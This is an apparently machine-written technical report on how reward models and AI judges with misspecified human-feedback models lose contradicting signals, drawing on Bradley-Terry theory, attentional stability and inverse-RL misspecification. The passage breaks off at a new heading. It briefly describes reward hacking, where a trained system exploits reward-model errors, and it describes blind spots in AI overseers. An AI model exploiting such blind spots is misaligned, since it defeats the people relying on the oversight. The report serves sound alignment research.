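# How reward models and AI overseers with a wrong model of human feedback come to ignore signals that contradict it

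## What a feedback model is and three ways it can lose a signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgements of the systems' outputs instead of a hand-written measure of success. It suits qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether an answer is helpful or a summary is fair. But when someone picks one answer over another, the choice doesn't reveal the reasons behind it, so a learning system needs some assumption about how the choice depends on what the person wants. The set of such assumptions is its *feedback model*. Researchers sometimes write this model as an equation, but often leave it implicit in the loss function, the quantity that training reduces.

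### From comparisons to a stand-in for people

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence for training language models. A base model first learns to predict text from a huge corpus, and then to imitate answers that experts wrote. Next, labellers see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the tutorial's example, a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One answer drafts a short apology with a new deadline, and the other advises the student just to say they were busy, because professors have to put up with it. From many such pairs, developers train a *reward model*, typically a language model with an extra output that gives one number per answer. The reward model then replaces the labellers and scores new answers that none of them has seen. Reinforcement learning pushes the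 main model towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

An *AI judge* is a language model that a developer prompts to do the same job, either by grading an output or by choosing between two. Zeng and colleagues mention judges as substitutes for human raters when developers measure how often one model's answers beat another's. Judges can also supply the training signal. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) fine-tunes judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples, then trains other models against their verdicts. A prompted judge may have no equation to inspect. Its assumptions about what people want and which evidence to trust come from the prompt and from whatever the underlying model learned earlier. In this report, "AI overseer" covers both kinds of system and anything else that evaluates an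 AI's output in place of a person.

### Two formulas and what they assume

The usual feedback model for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden reward r, and makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depend on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal rewards, the model predicts that a labeller is equally likely to prefer either. With a gap of 1, the chance of preferring the higher-reward answer is 73 per cent, and with a gap of 3 it is 95 per cent. Training looks for the rewards that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Only the differences matter, so adding ten to every reward changes no prediction. If 70 out of 100 labellers prefer A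 to B, the best fit to that pair alone is a gap of about 0.85. The model then treats the 30 who disagreed as random variation around a shared opinion.

The formula assumes that all labellers share one scale of worth, that each perceives an answer's worth with some random error and picks whichever answer looks better, and that only the gap in worth between the two answers affects how often they slip. People are known to violate these assumptions. Their preferences can be circular, favouring A over B, B over C, and C over A. Different labellers can also want different things, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that pairwise comparisons cannot then reveal the mix of labeller types. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds fatigue, instructions and expertise as further sources of departure, and recommends treating the formula as a local approximation to something messier.

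A more general formula covers feedback of many kinds. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat any piece of feedback as a choice c from a set of options, and model the person as *Boltzmann-rational*:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / (sum of exp(β · r(c′)) over every option c′)

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit they always choose the best. With two options and β = 1, the formula is Bradley-Terry again, so if the rewards differ by 1, the person picks the better option 73 per cent of the time. At β = 5, they pick it more than 99 per cent of the time.

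Under this model, the person knows the options, ranks them by the reward the system is trying to learn, and errs mostly when little is at stake. The options include things the person did not do. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so Jeon and colleagues treat the shutdown as evidence that the robot was about to do something bad. If the designer has the wrong set of options in mind, the system will draw the wrong conclusion from the same act. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes fixing β at one value for the overall noisiness of the feedback as standard practice.

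### Misspecification and the best-fitting wrong model

A feedback model is *misspecified* when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produces the feedback. A model whose only error is a badly chosen β isn't misspecified, because another value of β would match, and data can correct the error if β is free to vary.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that labellers may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The Bradley-Terry formula can fit such labellers quite well by giving confidence a high reward. The error lies in the further assumption that r measures what the labellers want. If they want accuracy, and r is meant to measure accuracy, then under the formula no β makes them likely to prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct one.

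Statisticians use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to describe which model a misspecified learner settles on. It measures how far a model is from the truth by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability, averaged over data drawn from the true process. The divergence is zero when the two probabilities agree, and large when the model gives a low probability to things that happen often.

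Berk proved in 1966 that a Bayesian learner who has ruled out the truth becomes certain of whichever remaining possibility has the smallest divergence from it, called the *best-fitting wrong model*. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an example in which a signal comes up *a* two times in three, but the learner considers only the hypotheses that *a* comes up four times in five or half the time. The divergences are 0.021 and 0.025 (in base-10 logarithms), so the learner converges on four in five. Although the difference is small, after a thousand draws in the true proportions, a learner who started from even odds favors four in five over half by about 2,700 to 1, even though both hypotheses are false.

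Reward models usually learn by maximum likelihood rather than Bayesian updating, but White showed in 1982 that the same divergence determines where maximum-likelihood fitting converges, as *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) notes. Making the model more flexible does not help by itself. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends the Bayesian result to models with infinitely many parameters, as long as the truth still lies outside them. These results assume unlimited data. A real reward model has far less, and its training may never find the best fit, so the theorems indicate the direction in which it drifts but not its exact endpoint.

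The best-fitting rewards can also get the direction of a preference wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers in two groups of two. Across the pairs that compare an answer from each group, the weighted average log-odds of preference lean towards the first group, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards give that group the lower mean score. Because the case was constructed, it does not show how often this happens.

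### How a contradicting signal gets lost

A *contradicting signal* is feedback or evidence that would be improbable if the overseer's feedback model or beliefs were right. Such signals could correct a wrong model, but they can fail to do so in three ways.

The overseer may never collect the signal, because on its own assumptions the signal would teach it nothing. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, give the example of a sceptic who may read a newspaper horoscope every day without checking its predictions against events, and so would not find out if they turned out to be right. They distinguish data that nobody gathers from data that someone sees but does not take in. In both cases the belief stays the same, and they call a wrong theory's survival through inattention "attentional stability". They write about people, but the likely counterpart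 in AI is a training process that sends labellers only the pairs about which the reward model is unsure, so labellers would never see a pair on which it is confidently wrong.

A feedback model can also lose a signal by treating it as noise. For example, a restaurant manager who believes that complaints come from bad moods may read thirty cards about cold soup as thirty bad moods. A Boltzmann-rational model with a low β can make the same mistake, because it treats choices as nearly random, so no choice is surprising. Still, a learner that discounts biased feedback does better than one that takes it at face value. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a learned β can approximate many known systematic biases and so improve the inferred reward, and that setting β too high is especially harmful. But β measures only how noisy the choices are, so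 it can't represent the direction of a bias.

In the third case, the judge sees the signal but overrules it, like a teacher who receives a revised answer key for a familiar quiz and keeps marking from memory. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, produced this behaviour in AI judges by replacing the reference answer with a different name. Judges often rejected an answer that matched the reference because it clashed with what they had learned in training. The replacement answers were deliberately false, so a judge that stuck to its own belief was often right about the world, but it failed at its task of grading against the reference.

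An overseer can also miss a signal because it was never given the relevant material, which is a different problem. A judge that grades a summary without the source document cannot catch an invented quotation, however good its assumptions, but whoever designed the input can fix this by attaching the document. Feedback goes uncollected, by contrast, when the overseer's own assumptions direct it away from the evidence. Wider access alone will not help in that case, because the overseer will not use it.

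### Neighbouring faults

*Label noise* is random error in feedback, and collecting more labels corrects for most of it. Suppose 90 per cent of labellers prefer A, and one label in ten is flipped by accident. The recorded share falls to 82 per cent, which shrinks the estimated gap, but A still wins, and more labels make that clearer. If labellers instead tend to prefer confidently stated errors, more labels strengthen the reward model's mistaken preference for them. Some feedback models explicitly allow for accidents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes one that assumes labellers choose completely at random in a tenth of cases. This accounts for accidental errors but does not correct a systematic bias.

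A learner with too little data can look like one with a wrong model, since both make errors, but only the first learner's errors disappear as data accumulates. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) compares two learners fitting a straight-line relation. One starts with a wrong guess about the coefficients, and its extra error shrinks away with more data. The other lacks one of the relevant variables, and some of its error remains however long it learns. The kind of data matters as well as the amount. In a simulated scientific search in *Stable but Wrong* (2026), a model settled on ranking a broad, accessible region above a narrow, remote one that was better, in all 19 runs that the experimenters had screened for the error. Across the paper's experiments, correcting the mistaken judgement depended on evidence that directly challenged it, and adding data in general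 did not correct it.

*Reward hacking* occurs further downstream, when the system in training exploits errors in the reward model by finding bad outputs that score well. Those errors may come from misspecification, too little data, or bugs. A reward model can have a misspecified feedback model even when no system is optimising against it. The two problems compound each other, because an error that contradicting feedback cannot correct stays open to exploitation for longer.

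### When a signal counts as ignored

An unchanged verdict alone is weak evidence that an overseer ignores a signal, because many changes to a signal should not affect the verdict. Stronger evidence is a case where the signal changes in a way that should change the verdict, but the overseer's verdict stays the same. If this happens across a whole class of contradicting signals, the overseer has a *blind spot*.

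*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns this into two measurements. The first is the share of irrelevant edits, such as a change of format or word order, that leave a judge's verdict unchanged. The second is the share of relevant edits that change the verdict. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, so a relevant edit might turn a claim that a method may help in one river basin into a claim about all basins. Seven judges scored 0.945 on the first measure and 0.319 on the second, which means they missed about two thirds of the relevant edits.

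Both numbers are necessary, because a judge that never changes its verdict passes every test of steadiness and one that changes it after any edit looks perfectly sensitive. A person also has to decide which edits matter, because an AI might have the same blind spot the test is meant to detect. Chen and colleagues had three human annotators make that decision.

For a reward model, the signal can be the training feedback. Experimenters can alter the labels systematically, retrain the model, and check whether its scores change accordingly. If an overseer never collects some feedback, experimenters can supply it by hand. If the verdict then changes, the signal was lost because the overseer didn't collect it. A control can help explain why a judge ignored a signal. When Lee and colleagues replaced the original reference with one that agreed with the judge's own belief, accuracy stayed nearly the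 same. So the judges could follow a reference, but failed to when they disagreed with it.

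## Theory: when a wrong model stops looking for contrary data

Berk's theorem describes where a learner with a wrong model ends up if it uses all of its data. People rarely use all of theirs, and they choose what to notice based on the same beliefs that the data might have corrected. Several economists have worked out the consequences. Their theory is about people, so applying it to reward models is an inference that needs its own argument.

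### Attention that follows belief

The idea goes back to Schwartzstein's *Selective Attention and Learning* (2009), a draft of a paper that appeared in 2014. In his model, a learner predicts an outcome from two variables. The learner always notices the first, but notes the second only while he thinks it likely enough to help with the prediction. He cannot later recall what he did not note.

In Schwartzstein's example, a student tries to predict whether people will be friendly. Everyone is friendly at play and unfriendly at work, whatever their occupation, but the student meets professors mostly at work. Of all his encounters, 25 per cent are with professors at work, 10 per cent with professors at play, 25 per cent with other people at work and 40 per cent with other people at play. If he never notices the setting, he concludes that professors are friendly 29 per cent of the time (0.10 out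 of 0.35) and other people 62 per cent (0.40 out of 0.65). Both figures correctly summarise what he noticed, so more meetings only make him surer that professors are less friendly, when the difference is really due to where he meets them.

Schwartzstein also considers a learner whose attention fluctuates, so that he sometimes notes the setting by chance and eventually learns to watch it. How fast he learns depends on how hard it is for him to explain his experience without the setting. This difficulty is not the same as his degree of bias, and a badly biased learner may take a very long time to learn.

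Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues turn this into a general framework. The person starts with a model π, a set of beliefs about how the world might work, which gives the truth zero probability. A *noticing strategy* sorts the possible histories so far into groups, and the person can tell two histories apart only if they fall into different groups. An attentional strategy combines this with a rule for acting on what the person notices. It is *sufficient* if, according to π, no other strategy would do better, so the person ignores only what they believe to be useless. A sufficient strategy is *minimal* if the person could not merge any more groups without expecting to do worse. The framework focuses on minimal strategies because attention takes a little effort, and people don't want to spend it on information they expect to be useless.

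Minimal strategies can be very coarse. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that it is always enough to notice only which actions look best today. For example, someone with a gym membership can ask each morning whether they feel like going without tracking how often they haven't.

A wrong model can persist even when something happens that it rules out. By Proposition 1 of the paper, a person following a minimal strategy never notices such an event. To notice it, they would have to separate the histories that contain it from those that don't. They see no benefit in doing so because they think the first kind never occurs, and a minimal strategy therefore leaves the histories merged. For example, a worker who is certain that she files her travel receipts as soon as she gets home has no reason to check whether she did.

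There is a slower route to discovery. The things a person does notice may, over time, fit some other model much better. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues track the ratio

P(nₜ | π) / P(nₜ | λ)

where nₜ is what the person has noticed by time t, and λ is a rival model, usually the true one. If there is some chance that the ratio comes arbitrarily close to zero as time goes on, π is attentionally unstable, because the rival can become infinitely more likely. Otherwise π is attentionally stable. The rival matters because low probability alone proves little. Every particular sequence of 1,000 coin tosses is wildly improbable, but 1,000 heads in a row makes people doubt the coin, since a biased coin explains it so much better.

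Psychologists have some evidence that people overlook what they aren't looking for. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists searched lung images for nodules. Many missed a superimposed gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, even when eye-tracking showed that they had looked straight at it. The experiment only partly supports the premise. The theory depends on people missing patterns that build up over years, which is different from overlooking one odd picture during a demanding search.

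### The patient who buys useless medicine

The framework's main example is a patient who keeps buying a cold medicine that does nothing. Suppose he recovers quickly from 60 per cent of his colds whether or not he takes it. He is sure that without it he would recover quickly from only 30 per cent. He is unsure how often he recovers quickly with it, so he pays attention to the colds he treats and correctly learns that the figure is 60 per cent. The medicine costs a fifth of what a quick recovery is worth to him.

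In general, he goes on buying if

believed rate without medicine < true rate with medicine − cost / benefit

and here 0.3 is less than 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If a quick recovery is worth 1, he expects each purchase to gain him 0.1 on balance. In fact it loses him 0.2, and he goes on losing it for ever.

He could find out. In the formal version of the example, he has an acquaintance who always makes the opposite choice, so there are untreated colds for him to observe. With full attention, the average evidence from each of them in favour of the truth would be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true rate and the believed one:

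0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.7) ≈ 0.19

Evidence is measured here in nats, the natural logarithm of the odds. A hundred untreated colds would typically supply 19.2 nats, or odds of roughly 200 million to one against his belief. But he thinks he already knows how untreated colds go, so his minimal strategy does not distinguish quick recoveries from slow ones. What he notices about them is then equally probable under both models, so it gives him no evidence, however many colds he observes.

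If he had made a smaller error and believed that 45 per cent of untreated colds end quickly, he would have decided that the medicine was not worth buying, and the error would have done him no harm.

Uncertainty could have helped him too. Suppose he thinks the rate without medicine is either 30 or 50 per cent, and his doctor asks him to keep an exact count. The count will settle near 60 per cent. Each cold adds an average of about 0.02 nats of evidence against even the closer guess, so the odds against it are only about 7 to 1 after a hundred colds but more than 500 million to 1 after a thousand. The exact count is essential because, if he only needed to decide whether to buy the medicine, he could conclude that 50 per cent was right, stop buying, and never learn that both guesses were wrong.

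### Which errors last

Failing to ask a question is generally a more durable mistake than asking it with the wrong answers in mind. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues show that in an unchanging environment, some errors can persist whatever the person's goals. These include neglecting a variable that helps predict the outcome, leaving out an outcome that does happen, and being completely certain about everything that matters. Overly coarse categories, like neglected variables, persist because the person never records the distinction that would show a category to be a mixture.

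Their field example of a neglected variable is a 2014 study by Hanna and colleagues, which reported that Indonesian seaweed farmers seemed to persistently get pod size (the size of the pieces they plant) wrong. The farmers had plenty of data to learn from and a strong financial incentive to get it right, but they did not think pod size mattered. The theory predicts this mistake, but the example does not establish why it persisted. People can also fail to learn from good data because the right comparison is hard to work out, or because they look at the data but misread it.

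People tend to discover other errors by accident. Those who think a miracle oil makes them younger, and want to know how often it works, will keep count and find that it never does. If they also think it works better for some people than for others, they have to keep track of who used it, which also exposes the mistake. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues suggest this may be why people so rarely hold on to categories that are too fine.

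Whether anyone finds an error depends surprisingly little on how much harm it does. For any wrong model, one can construct a decision in which the error is stable and the resulting loss is arbitrarily large. People use their wrong model to judge the value of the missing data, and if that value is zero, raising the stakes doesn't change it. One of the paper's examples is a bagel seller whom Levitt studied in 2016. The seller, a trained economist, chose sensible quantities but persistently set poor prices. The accounts soon show a mistake about demand at the current price, but never one about demand at some other price. Levitt found the pricing error in the seller's own records.

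Knowing a true fact can keep someone from discovering an error, because they no longer need to work that fact out from data that might have exposed the error. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite an experiment by Esponda and colleagues on base-rate neglect, the habit of ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case. Participants who had been told some of the underlying probabilities made less use of feedback to correct themselves than participants who had to learn those probabilities from experience. For the same reason, an outside consultant who shares all of a firm's misconceptions can still catch one of them. She has to learn things that the firm's staff already know, and in doing so she sees figures that they had stopped reading.

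An error that is stable without an archive of past outcomes remains stable with one, because the person sees no reason to consult it. Delegation makes matters worse, because people who can hand their decisions to an algorithm that does what they currently think best always have a stable way to stay wrong. The paper's example is a hypothetical ride-share firm whose customers react sharply when a fare rises from $14.99 to $15.00. The firm's pricing software assumes that demand changes smoothly, and if the firm follows the software's recommendations, it never has to look at the figures that would reveal the sharp change in demand.

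The theory exaggerates people's capacity to ignore things. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues acknowledge that some facts are hard to miss, and that a man who keeps using hair tonic may well notice that he is still bald. They also leave out motivated reasoning. Their other assumptions make errors easier to discover than they are in life, because attention takes almost no effort, data are plentiful and people can look up the past whenever they want. An error that persists under these assumptions would probably also persist when discovery is harder.

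### Wrong models that survive a fair comparison

A wrong model can last even when the person using it pays attention to all the data. Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studies such a person, who also has a rival model available. She switches to the rival when everything she has seen so far is more probable under it than under her current model by more than some factor α. But her current model determines her actions, and her actions determine what she sees.

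Ba's example is an artist who knows that his sales equal (effort + talent) × demand, plus some noise. His talent is really 1 and demand is 2. He can choose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, at a cost of effort × (effort + 0.5), and the best choice is 1. Suppose he overrates his talent at 2. His sales are lower than he expects, so he blames weak demand and cuts his effort to zero. His average sales are then (0 + 1) × 2 = 2, and his wrong model, with demand at 1, also predicts (0 + 2) × 1 = 2. Under that model, zero effort is the best choice. The true model predicts his sales no better, so he has no reason to switch to it. He earns 2 on average, when an effort of 1 would earn him 2.5 after its cost.

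An artist who instead underrates his talent, believing it to be 0, eventually gives up his model, however reluctant he is to switch. At an effort of 1 his sales average 4, so he infers that demand is 4 and works harder. At an effort of 2 they average 6, so he infers that demand is 3 and eases off again. No single level of demand explains both results, so the evidence against his model keeps growing.

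Even if a model would fit perfectly in the long run, the person might switch away from it before then. Ba shows that for a model to survive against every possible rival, the person must also start with a probability above 1/α on the beliefs they would eventually settle on under that model. Someone who switches only at odds of 20 to 1 (α = 20) must therefore start with more than 5 per cent on those beliefs. A simple wrong model can pass this test more easily than a complicated true one, in which the probability is spread over more possibilities. A model whose long-run fit is imperfect fails even if its only rivals are close variants, because a small change towards the truth would always fit better. Such a model can survive if the close variants must also share its structure, for example if every rival demand curve has to be a straight line. The person then settles into what economists call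 a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), applies the argument to investors. Extreme pessimists stay out of the stock market, so they never see evidence that would change their minds, while extreme optimists trade and gradually learn what the market is like.

A person's choices can also turn a harmless bias into a harmful one. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (He, 2018) describes hiring managers who expect bad luck to be followed by good, and who stop interviewing once they find a strong candidate. Their records therefore contain runs of weak candidates but no runs of strong ones. The weak runs surprise them and make them too pessimistic about the labour pool. If they could also see the candidates they would have interviewed had they continued, they would judge the pool correctly despite the bias.

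Recent work narrows the range of errors that can last in this way. Many settings of a model's parameters often fit the data equally well, and Berk's theorem doesn't determine which of them Bayesian updating favours. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, proves that it favours explanations that depend on few coincidences, and among those, the ones whose coincidences need to hold only roughly. For example, a worker whose career has stalled may have no ability, in which case her circumstances could be anything, or she may have some ability that her circumstances cancel exactly. Both explanations fit perfectly, but the second needs two quantities to take exact values and the first needs only one, so after t observations the odds in favour of the first have grown roughly in proportion to √t.

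Jin applies this to a bank that predicts its profit on loans with a very small neural network. The bank pays extra to lend to only two kinds of applicants, because it believes that lending to anyone else would lose money. It never lends to anyone else, so its data cannot contradict that belief. But the belief requires the network to output exactly zero for both accepted kinds and something else for the rest. The bank's beliefs drift toward the simpler view that applicants' characteristics don't affect profit at all, and it stops paying to restrict its lending.

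This gives some reason to hope that wrong beliefs about untried options will fade without anyone testing them, but I would not rely on it much for reward models.

The simplest explanation can be false. In another of Jin's examples, someone who gets three or more decisions exactly right concludes that wrong decisions carry no penalty, because this explanation requires one coincidence instead of three, and she goes back to doing nothing. The proof also assumes exact Bayesian updating from a prior that rules out no parameter value, so it does not cover the patient who is certain about his untreated colds.

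### From people to reward learners

Training an ordinary reward model uses every comparison in the dataset, whether or not it fits what the model has learned so far. The closest counterpart to channelled attention in a reward learner, if there is one, is the choice of what goes into the dataset, and developers make most of those choices. (The attention layers inside language models are unrelated. They control how much each part of a text affects the processing of the other parts.)

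The most obvious candidate is the choice of queries, when the reward model's own uncertainty determines which pairs labellers see. This is closer to Ba's artist than to the patient, because Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues assume that people's actions do not affect what they could observe. If nobody requests a comparison, there is no record of it to overlook. Developers can therefore correct inattention by rereading their logs, but to fill a gap in the queries they have to ask new questions, as researchers do in simulated experiments on query selection.

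The features a reward model receives match Schwartzstein's theory more closely. Suppose tired labellers give everything low grades, and long answers tend to reach them late in the day. If the training data omit the time of each grade, the reward model will learn that people dislike long answers, just as the student learned that professors are unfriendly. Collecting more grades in the same way will not correct this error.

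The clearest parallel may be in what developers log and check. Under the Bradley-Terry model, once we know how often labellers compared each pair, the number of wins for each answer contains all the information in the data about the rewards. A developer who trusts the model could keep those totals and delete the rest. Suppose labellers compare each pair of three answers 100 times, and their preferences are circular: A beats B 80 times, B beats C 80 times, and C beats A 80 times. Each answer wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, so the best-fitting rewards are equal, and the totals are what we would expect if labellers chose at random.

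The full log contains about 0.19 nats of evidence per comparison against that reading, almost the same as for the patient's untreated colds, and about 58 nats in all. A developer who kept the full log could still miss this evidence, because equal rewards give an average training loss of ln 2, or 0.69, exactly what labellers tossing coins would produce. The developer would see the pattern only by comparing the fit with that of a model that allows circular preferences, and a developer who is sure the Bradley-Terry model is right has no reason to try one.

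The theory's assumption of certainty also holds for the feedback model in this example, because no setting of the rewards can produce a circular pattern. The model therefore gives such a pattern zero probability, however large the network that computes the rewards. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues note that, in their framework, a person who gave the truth even a tiny probability would eventually discover it. As far as anyone can tell, a prompted AI judge has no fixed list of possibilities, so the theory gives less reason to expect the same kind of permanent error from it.

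No one seems to have published a measurement of attentional stability in a reward learner, although machine-learning researchers may have measured something equivalent under another name. Following the definition, experimenters could record all the feedback, including answers to questions that the learner would not have asked. They would then compute the likelihood ratio between the learner's feedback model and a better one, first on the full record and then on only the part that the learner or its developers actually use. If the evidence against the feedback model kept growing on the full record but levelled off on the part in use, the error would be attentionally stable. A finite experiment could only suggest this, because the definition concerns the limit. The experimenters would also have to write down the better model first.

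## Theory: what a learner concludes from feedback it cannot fit

A learner can also use every comparison it receives and still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose three equal groups of labellers rank three answers from best to worst. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. All the labellers know their preferences and report them without error. Yet two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

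Each answer wins half of its comparisons, as in the earlier example of circular preferences, so the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are equal. The reward model treats the panel as indifferent, although every labeller on it has a clear favourite.

The average training loss is again ln 2, or 0.693 nats per comparison. A model that predicted the true rates would get

−(2/3) × ln(2/3) − (1/3) × ln(1/3) ≈ 0.637

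About 120 comparisons would typically favour the true rates over equal rewards by 1,000 to 1, even though the gap looks small. But developers expect labellers to disagree, so they can easily attribute a loss of 0.693 to label noise. To find out that 0.637 was possible, they would need either a preference model that can represent cycles or many votes on the same pair, which preference datasets for language models seldom contain.

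A, B and C tie only if labellers compare each pair equally often. If they compare A with B twice as often as either of the other pairs, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. The reward model then ranks A above C and C above B, although two thirds of the labellers prefer C to A and two thirds prefer B to C. Doubling the comparisons between B and C instead would put B first, and doubling those between C and A would put C first. The labellers' preferences are the same in all three cases, so the rankings differ only because of how often each pair is compared.

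### Slightly wrong models of one person

The panel has no single reward for a learner to recover. Most of the general theory assumes an easier case, in which one person has one true reward and the learner is only slightly wrong about how that reward leads to behaviour. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether the inferred reward is then only slightly wrong too. Their learner observes a person's actions and chooses the reward parameters that make those actions most probable under its model of people. They measure the model's error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's.

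The first result covers problems with a continuous range of actions. For any model of human behavior and any set of observed actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, and whose most likely actions are the observed ones, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. For that person, the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two settings of those parameters.

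One of their examples shows how this can happen. The actions are numbers from 0 to 1, and a parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers bring more reward. Suppose someone picks 0.95. Under a Boltzmann-rational model, this suggests that θ is high. But people with a θ below 0.001 might have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely to pick a number within some tiny distance of 0.95. If that distance is small enough, they still almost never pick such a number, so the quirk barely changes their overall behaviour. Yet 0.95 is now their most likely choice, so a learner that knew about the quirk would conclude that θ is close to zero.

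Hong and colleagues regard this as unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to sit exactly where the data happen to fall. Their second result rules such quirks out by assuming that choice probabilities are *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Then

expected squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

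where c measures how sharply the logarithm of each choice probability curves as the parameters change. A better model of people therefore guarantees a better reward, though not in equal measure. Since the bound is on the squared error, cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the guaranteed limit on the typical error. If c is small, the limit may be too loose to be useful.

Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails. The condition still sounds natural, because someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla when the chocolate gets better.

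Their experiments support the more hopeful result. In three small grid worlds, the learner had to infer how much a distant goal was worth to a simulated demonstrator, who could settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted. In a version of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the learner had to infer the landing pad's location from demonstrators who misjudged the engines or had not finished training. In every case, the error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the learner's model of the demonstrator, but less than proportionally.

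Ten people then played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained one policy to imitate all ten players, then shifted the learner's model of the players in steps from near-perfect play towards that policy. As they did so, the learner's estimate of the landing pad's position became steadily more accurate.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the learner had only one number to infer and its model moved straight towards the truth. A real attempt to improve a model of people may fix one error and introduce another. The guarantee also does not carry over directly to reward models. In a table of Bradley-Terry rewards, the probability of choosing A over B does not depend on the reward of C, so the curvature in the direction of C's reward is zero and the guarantee's condition fails. There is no general reason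 to expect a neural network to satisfy that condition.

### Wrong rewards that fit perfectly

A poor fit is a clue that something is wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study learners without that clue, which have unlimited data and find a reward that, under their model, reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. They call a model misspecified whenever it differs from the rule the person really follows, even if some reward fits perfectly. Under this broader definition, a badly chosen β counts as misspecification.

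They work out which errors each common model of behaviour can tolerate. The Boltzmann-rational model does fairly well. A learner using it still finds the optimal behaviour as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. If the learner needs the person's full ranking of possible ways of behaving, the model can be wrong only about β. A third model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people trade reward against keeping their options varied. If the learner needs the full ranking, this model can be wrong only about the weight on variety. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error.

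None of these models tolerates a wrong discount rate (how much less a reward counts for each step of delay) or a wrong account of what actions lead to. Suppose a person doesn't care whether they visit a certain room, which people always leave after one step. The person values a reward one step away at 99 per cent of an immediate one, but the learner assumes 98 per cent. One reward that fits the person's indifference pays 98 for entering the room and charges 100 for leaving it, because

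98 − 0.98 × 100 = 0

At the person's real discount rate, the same reward makes each visit worth 98 − 99 = −1, so the learner has wrongly concluded that the person dislikes the room. Multiplying both amounts by a thousand makes the inferred dislike a thousand times stronger and fits the behaviour just as well.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure such errors on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all ways of behaving identically and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. If the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. They also prove that for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred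 reward.

These are worst cases, and some look avoidable. A learner that preferred simple rewards would explain the person's indifference to the room with a reward of zero, which fits equally well. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some failures, as long as the true reward is still included.

Their measure also disregards how strongly people feel. Someone who barely cares about anything might slightly prefer one option, and a tiny change in behaviour could reverse the inferred preference. The measure counts this reversal as the worst possible error, though acting on it would leave the person only slightly worse off. They object, in turn, that the distance Hong and colleagues use can be large between two rewards that rank everything identically and small between two that rank everything in opposite orders. They also object to the assumption that a single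 reward fits best. Much of the apparent conflict between the optimistic and pessimistic results comes from these different ideas of what counts as a large error.

The results about discounting matter less for reward models trained on comparisons, because a choice between two finished answers involves no sequence of steps. The theorem about the Boltzmann-rational model is more relevant. It shows that if people chose from the full set of answers and picked the best one most often, the best answer would get the highest reward, even if the Boltzmann formula were wrong about everything else. But the theorem doesn't cover the panel's labellers, because they choose between only two answers at a time and no set of rewards reproduces their choices.

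### Feedback that is biased on some questions

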